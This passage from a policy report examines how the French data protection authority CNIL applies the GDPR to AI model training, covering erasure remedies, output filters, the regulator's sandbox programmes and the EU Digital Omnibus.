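Respondents agreed more about cost. Nobody who answered the questionnaire said that developers should have to retrain after every request, and some thought retraining was always disproportionate. In the parallel consultation on rights, a second group told the CNIL that retraining every six months or so would be reasonable, and one company pointed out that most commercial models get regular updates anyway. That undermines the claim that retraining is always too expensive, since a developer already planning to train a new version can leave out the cook's remark at little extra cost.

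Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch, and may eventually be a cheaper option. Respondents in both consultations called it immature, and the CNIL describes it as promising but still under research.

For now, the alternative to retraining a model is to filter its outputs. The draft that the CNIL published during Pailhès's tenure proposed retraining as the remedy for models and did not mention output filters. The final version added them after most of those who commented had supported them. One trade association doubted that filters worked well enough. Another contributor questioned whether the GDPR lets a developer avoid retraining, since it contains no explicit exception for this.

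A filter doesn't erase anything in the ordinary sense of the word, and the CNIL itself says that filters deal with some of a model's effects "without deleting data from the model itself". It argues that the right to erasure isn't absolute, so a developer that can justify not retraining may owe the person something less than erasure. This is persuasive for a chatbot that people can reach only through the company's own service, because the cook mainly wants nobody to read about her diabetes there.

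The argument for relying on a filter is much less persuasive once a developer has published the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter, and the developer can't force them to install a corrected version. One respondent to the CNIL questionnaire proposed banning the open release of models that have memorised personal data, unless an exception applied. In July 2025 the CNIL deferred the question of open models to a later set of recommendations.

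## The argument that privacy law need not block French AI

Pailhès's job as AI coordinator was to get more AI built in France. At the September 2019 hearing, he said the strategy's two main aims were to keep the value created by AI in France and to develop an ethical model for AI. He said AI elsewhere was under political influence, mainly from Asia, and commercial influence, mainly from North America, and he wanted Europe to assert its own model. He said ethics would help Europe stand out, though China had recently adopted ethical principles too. No comparable statement by him from 2018 has been found.

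The Assemblée nationale minutes also show that he liked to work out rules through pilot projects. The government picked six for the Health Data Hub before the organisation legally existed, and planned to use them to develop a doctrine on access to the data. He wanted to avoid requiring every project to pass through local committees that would end up stopping it.

Three years later, as a CNIL director, Pailhès (2022) asked in *Trente ans après le don du web gratuit et ouvert* whether the web had given people the independence its founders hoped for. It is the only signed article found from his time at the CNIL. He wrote that the privacy paradox showed how poorly individuals' legal tools worked in practice. He still thought the GDPR, which divides the work between companies, individuals and authorities, should correct "the least desired behaviours". He mentioned AI because the debates on regulating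 it had produced the principle of human agency, and he expected future AI rules to strengthen the right not to be subject to an automated decision. He didn't discuss training data or French companies.

Pailhès defended European regulation in both 2019 and 2022. In 2019 he presented rules as a way to get people to share their data, and in 2022 as a way to put individuals back at the centre of policy. The difference may come from the subject, since the first was an answer about industrial strategy and the second an essay about the web. The record doesn't show that his position changed when he changed jobs, or what he thought after ChatGPT, launched in late November 2022, made training data a public issue.

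### The CNIL's case

The CNIL made its own argument in 2023, while Pailhès was director. Its May action plan was to understand AI systems, guide their development, support innovative companies and audit the results. In October, it announced that AI development was compatible with the GDPR if developers respected certain conditions and "red lines", and that citizens would trust AI only if they did. Pailhès had made a similar point about trust in 2019, but that point is common among European officials and doesn't show that he wrote the announcement.

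Pailhès argued that the GDPR's principles are general enough to cover AI, that developers struggle mostly because they don't know how the principles apply, and that the regulator can tell them. The CNIL repeated this argument in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit and four months after Pailhès left, which suggests it was the institution's position rather than one director's.

### Whether the principles fit

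A law about data processing doesn't have to name each new technique. Leautier and Artola called the GDPR's requirements "general principles" in the April 2024 webinar. Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president, explained more fully in her September 2023 testimony, *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l’Assemblée nationale*, that AI is the latest generation of data-processing algorithms and that the CNIL has regulated data processing since 1978.

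Some of the people the CNIL consulted said the rules on purpose, minimisation, storage and reuse would hinder or even prevent AI research. The CNIL replied with flexible readings of the first three. On reuse, it said developers could train on existing datasets, including public web data, if the collection was not manifestly unlawful and the new purpose was compatible with the original one. The Lille company could perhaps use an archive of cooking threads that a university had compiled, but not one that obviously came from a hack.

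These readings are defensible, but a developer can't learn very much about its own model from a principle flexible enough to cover every kind. Some of the uncertainty that the CNIL wanted to remove comes from the generality it relied on.

Privacy law also fits AI poorly in some places. Denis told the deputies that it was "technically impossible" to apply the right of rectification to data inside a trained model, since that would require retraining it completely. She suggested add-on modules to correct the errors instead. The CNIL's later guidance still made retraining the default remedy.

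The CNIL itself sometimes wants a new law. Its secretary general, Louis Dutheillet de la Mothe, told Paris councillors on 27 September 2024 that some uses of AI-assisted cameras in public places couldn't go ahead until a law authorised them (minutes in Ville de Paris, *Auditions d’acteurs du secteur de l’intelligence artificielle (IA)*, 2024). The CNIL has also asked for a law on scraping. It therefore claims only that developers can train models within the GDPR, though not for every purpose.

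### Whether uncertainty is the obstacle

The CNIL said that all the main French players it had met, whether companies, laboratories or public authorities, had a strong need for legal certainty. According to Dutheillet de la Mothe, they told the CNIL that they didn't understand the rules, didn't know whether what they were doing was legal, and feared that someone would one day declare it illegal and their bank would cut off their funding.

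The worry about the bank is plausible, because a lender can estimate what it costs to filter a dataset much more easily than it can price the risk that a regulator will order a company to withdraw its only product.

But companies that find a law too strict also have reason to call it unclear, and the two complaints need different remedies. A clear "no" helps the Lille company if it only wants to know whether it may scrape members-only forums, but makes things worse if it needs those forums. When the CNIL published its drafts, clarity was not enough for many companies, because they objected to what the rules required, such as letting people opt out without giving a reason and listing sources in detail.

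The CNIL also didn't compare legal uncertainty with other obstacles. In 2019 Pailhès talked mostly about those other obstacles. Foreign companies were luring French researchers away with higher salaries. The French cloud company OVH was a twentieth the size of Amazon's cloud business, and both were growing by about 30% a year, so the gap in size was widening. He cited a press estimate that the Chinese government was investing $13.5 billion in AI over three years, against France's €1.5 billion over about five. He didn't list the GDPR among the obstacles, but he was presenting a spending programme and would have talked about money in any case.

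### Evidence that the GDPR has slowed AI firms

No study found for this report isolates the GDPR's effect on French AI developers. Pailhès's figures show a growing sector. The public investment bank had counted 552 French AI start-ups, which had raised €2.1 billion, and a newer count put the number at 650. These figures date from more than a year after the GDPR began to apply, so the law hadn't stopped people from starting AI companies, though the sector might have grown faster without it.

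American and Chinese companies also have more capital and larger cloud providers, so simply comparing them with French companies wouldn't settle whether privacy law blocks French AI. The GDPR can also apply to companies outside Europe. By May 2023 the CNIL had received several complaints about OpenAI and opened an investigation. A small French company may still find compliance harder than OpenAI does, because it has fewer customers to spread the legal costs over.

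At the 2019 hearing, the deputy Cédric Villani, whose report had led to the French AI strategy, relayed a harsher view from the AI specialist Kai-Fu Lee. Villani said Lee believed that Europe was paralysed by regulation, hesitation and its difficulty agreeing on anything. Villani wanted France to test that view by comparing its progress with its competitors'.

### What guidance can remove

Dutheillet de la Mothe described the CNIL's guidance as a bargain in which the CNIL will consider developers compliant if they follow it. He acknowledged that European authorities would take longer to reach a position and would disagree with the guidance on some point, and that a court would disagree on another. The CNIL would then announce that it had changed its advice.

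Following the guide has some value, especially to a company whose bank wants to see that the French regulator accepts its methods. But that acceptance doesn't bind courts or other countries' authorities, and the company can't know which parts of the guide will turn out to be wrong.

Guidance also takes time. In September 2023 Denis said the CNIL meant to publish its doctrine on generative AI before the end of the year. The first drafts came out in October, but the final sheets on legitimate interest and scraping didn't come out until June 2025. Developers who didn't want to wait had to rely on their own reading of the law when training their models.

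### The sandbox

The CNIL also advises selected projects directly. Its "sandbox" programme has a yearly theme, while a separate "enhanced support" programme takes projects on any subject.

| Programme | Participants |
| --- | --- |
| Health sandbox, 2021 | 12 projects |
| Education sandbox, 2022 | 10 projects |
| Sandbox on AI in public services, 2023–2024 | 3 projects, including one on water consumption by the Nantes metropolitan authority |
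| Enhanced support, first round, 2023 | 3 companies, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI models and data |

In written answers to a parliamentary questionnaire, Denis said the CNIL had created both programmes to reconcile innovation with privacy. Dutheillet de la Mothe said enhanced support lasts six months, during which the CNIL meets the organisation every two weeks or every month. They agree on a list of legal or technical problems, such as how to encrypt a database or transfer personal data securely, and work through them one at a time. The project must be fairly mature, and the organisation must commit its own staff.

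A city might want the help when it handles water data. Dutheillet de la Mothe described a model trained on customer records that reveals a woman's water consumption, address and meter code when someone asks about her. It is easier to deal with that before training than after residents complain. He had in mind the Linky electricity meter. The CNIL considered the meter legitimate but badly configured, and ordered its operators to make changes after the public had already reacted badly.

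The CNIL has published the recommendations it made to the participants in the 2023–2024 sandbox, so other public bodies can use them. The recommendations do not show whether the sandbox removed an obstacle. That would require finding out which projects went into use and comparing them with similar projects the CNIL had rejected. No such evaluation has turned up.

The bigger limitation is scale. The three sandboxes took 25 projects in total, not all of them necessarily AI projects, while France already had some 650 AI start-ups in 2019. Dutheillet de la Mothe said the programmes took a great deal of staff time. Denis told the deputies in 2023 that the CNIL could expand its support for innovation only if its workforce grew. By then it was receiving 16,000 complaints a year, more than twice as many as in 2016. Direct support can help a few companies a lot, but most of the others will have to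 make do with the published guidance.

### Whether the CNIL concedes too much

Privacy advocates had the opposite complaint, as the civil society responses to the scraping consultation showed. They argued that the CNIL had adapted the principles to what the industry was already doing.

The support programmes raise a further concern, since the CNIL may one day have to investigate a company it has advised. In *Proposition de résolution européenne*, senators Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026) warned of a high risk of regulatory capture in AI, because the companies know much more about the technology than the authorities do. They were writing about public institutions in general and didn't accuse the CNIL of anything.

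The National Assembly mission that heard Denis produced Pradal and Rambaud's *Les défis de l’intelligence artificielle générative*, a report on generative AI and personal data. The parliamentary science office, which had heard Pailhès in 2019, considered a broader report on 28 November 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »*, 2024). A few months later, deputies had to decide whether to give the CNIL a legal mandate to promote AI innovation as part of a bill to simplify business rules.

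The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on draft laws, had given an unfavourable opinion of the mandate. Bothorel (2025) cited that opinion in *Amendement n° CS748*, which proposed deleting the mandate, but then withdrew the amendment. A committee adopted Terlier and Bothorel's *Amendement n° CS224* (2025), which sought to restore the government's original wording on the ground that the Senate's changes were premature. Companies might welcome a regulator with a duty to promote AI, but such a duty would make it harder to answer the charge that the CNIL is too close to them.

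The CNIL says it does both jobs. Denis told the deputies that support had to come with the capacity to audit AI systems, and the CNIL had already opened its investigation of OpenAI when she spoke. Dutheillet de la Mothe said no wave of technology would make the CNIL give up on fundamental rights. He also said it didn't want people to say in twenty years that the United States had the tech giants and Europe had the GDPR. The Kaspr fine somewhat supports his first statement, though it didn't concern AI training.

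### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital rules. One part would amend the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, and another would amend the GDPR. The package followed a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for simpler digital rules to make Europe more competitive.

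EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act part on 7 May 2026. It postpones obligations for some high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and delays the requirement to mark AI-generated content by six months. The GDPR part was still a proposal on 13 May, when Morin-Desailly and Daniel submitted their resolution for the Senate's European affairs committee. Among other things, the proposal would change the definition of personal data. The senators called the consequences for people's rights potentially dangerous, and said AI should get no privileges over sensitive data without sufficient safeguards.

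The proposal counts against the view that existing law suffices, because the Commission would have had less reason to reopen the GDPR if it thought guidance had solved the problem. But the senators complained that the Commission had published no impact assessment, so the proposal is evidence of what the Commission wants rather than of how much the GDPR has hindered AI companies. And the CNIL had argued only that developers can train models lawfully under the GDPR, which can be true even if a looser law would suit them better.

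The amendments could also bring back some of the uncertainty that the CNIL has spent years trying to reduce. A narrower definition of personal data would remove some training data from the GDPR's scope, and the CNIL would have to revise its how-to sheets to match. Until courts had interpreted the new wording, the Lille company would again be unsure which of its forum posts the law covered.

The senators did welcome less paperwork for small companies and better coordination between EU laws. They also wanted data protection authorities to take part systematically in the AI Act's sandboxes. Their position is close to the CNIL's approach of keeping the protections and helping companies comply.

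By June 2026 the CNIL was also dealing with the overlap between the GDPR and the AI Act. Its head of economic affairs, Nacera Bekhat, said in an interview that it would prioritize guidance for companies subject to both laws. She warned that treating them as separate compliance exercises could create an unnecessary burden (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR-AI Act interplay is key priority for French digital regulator*).
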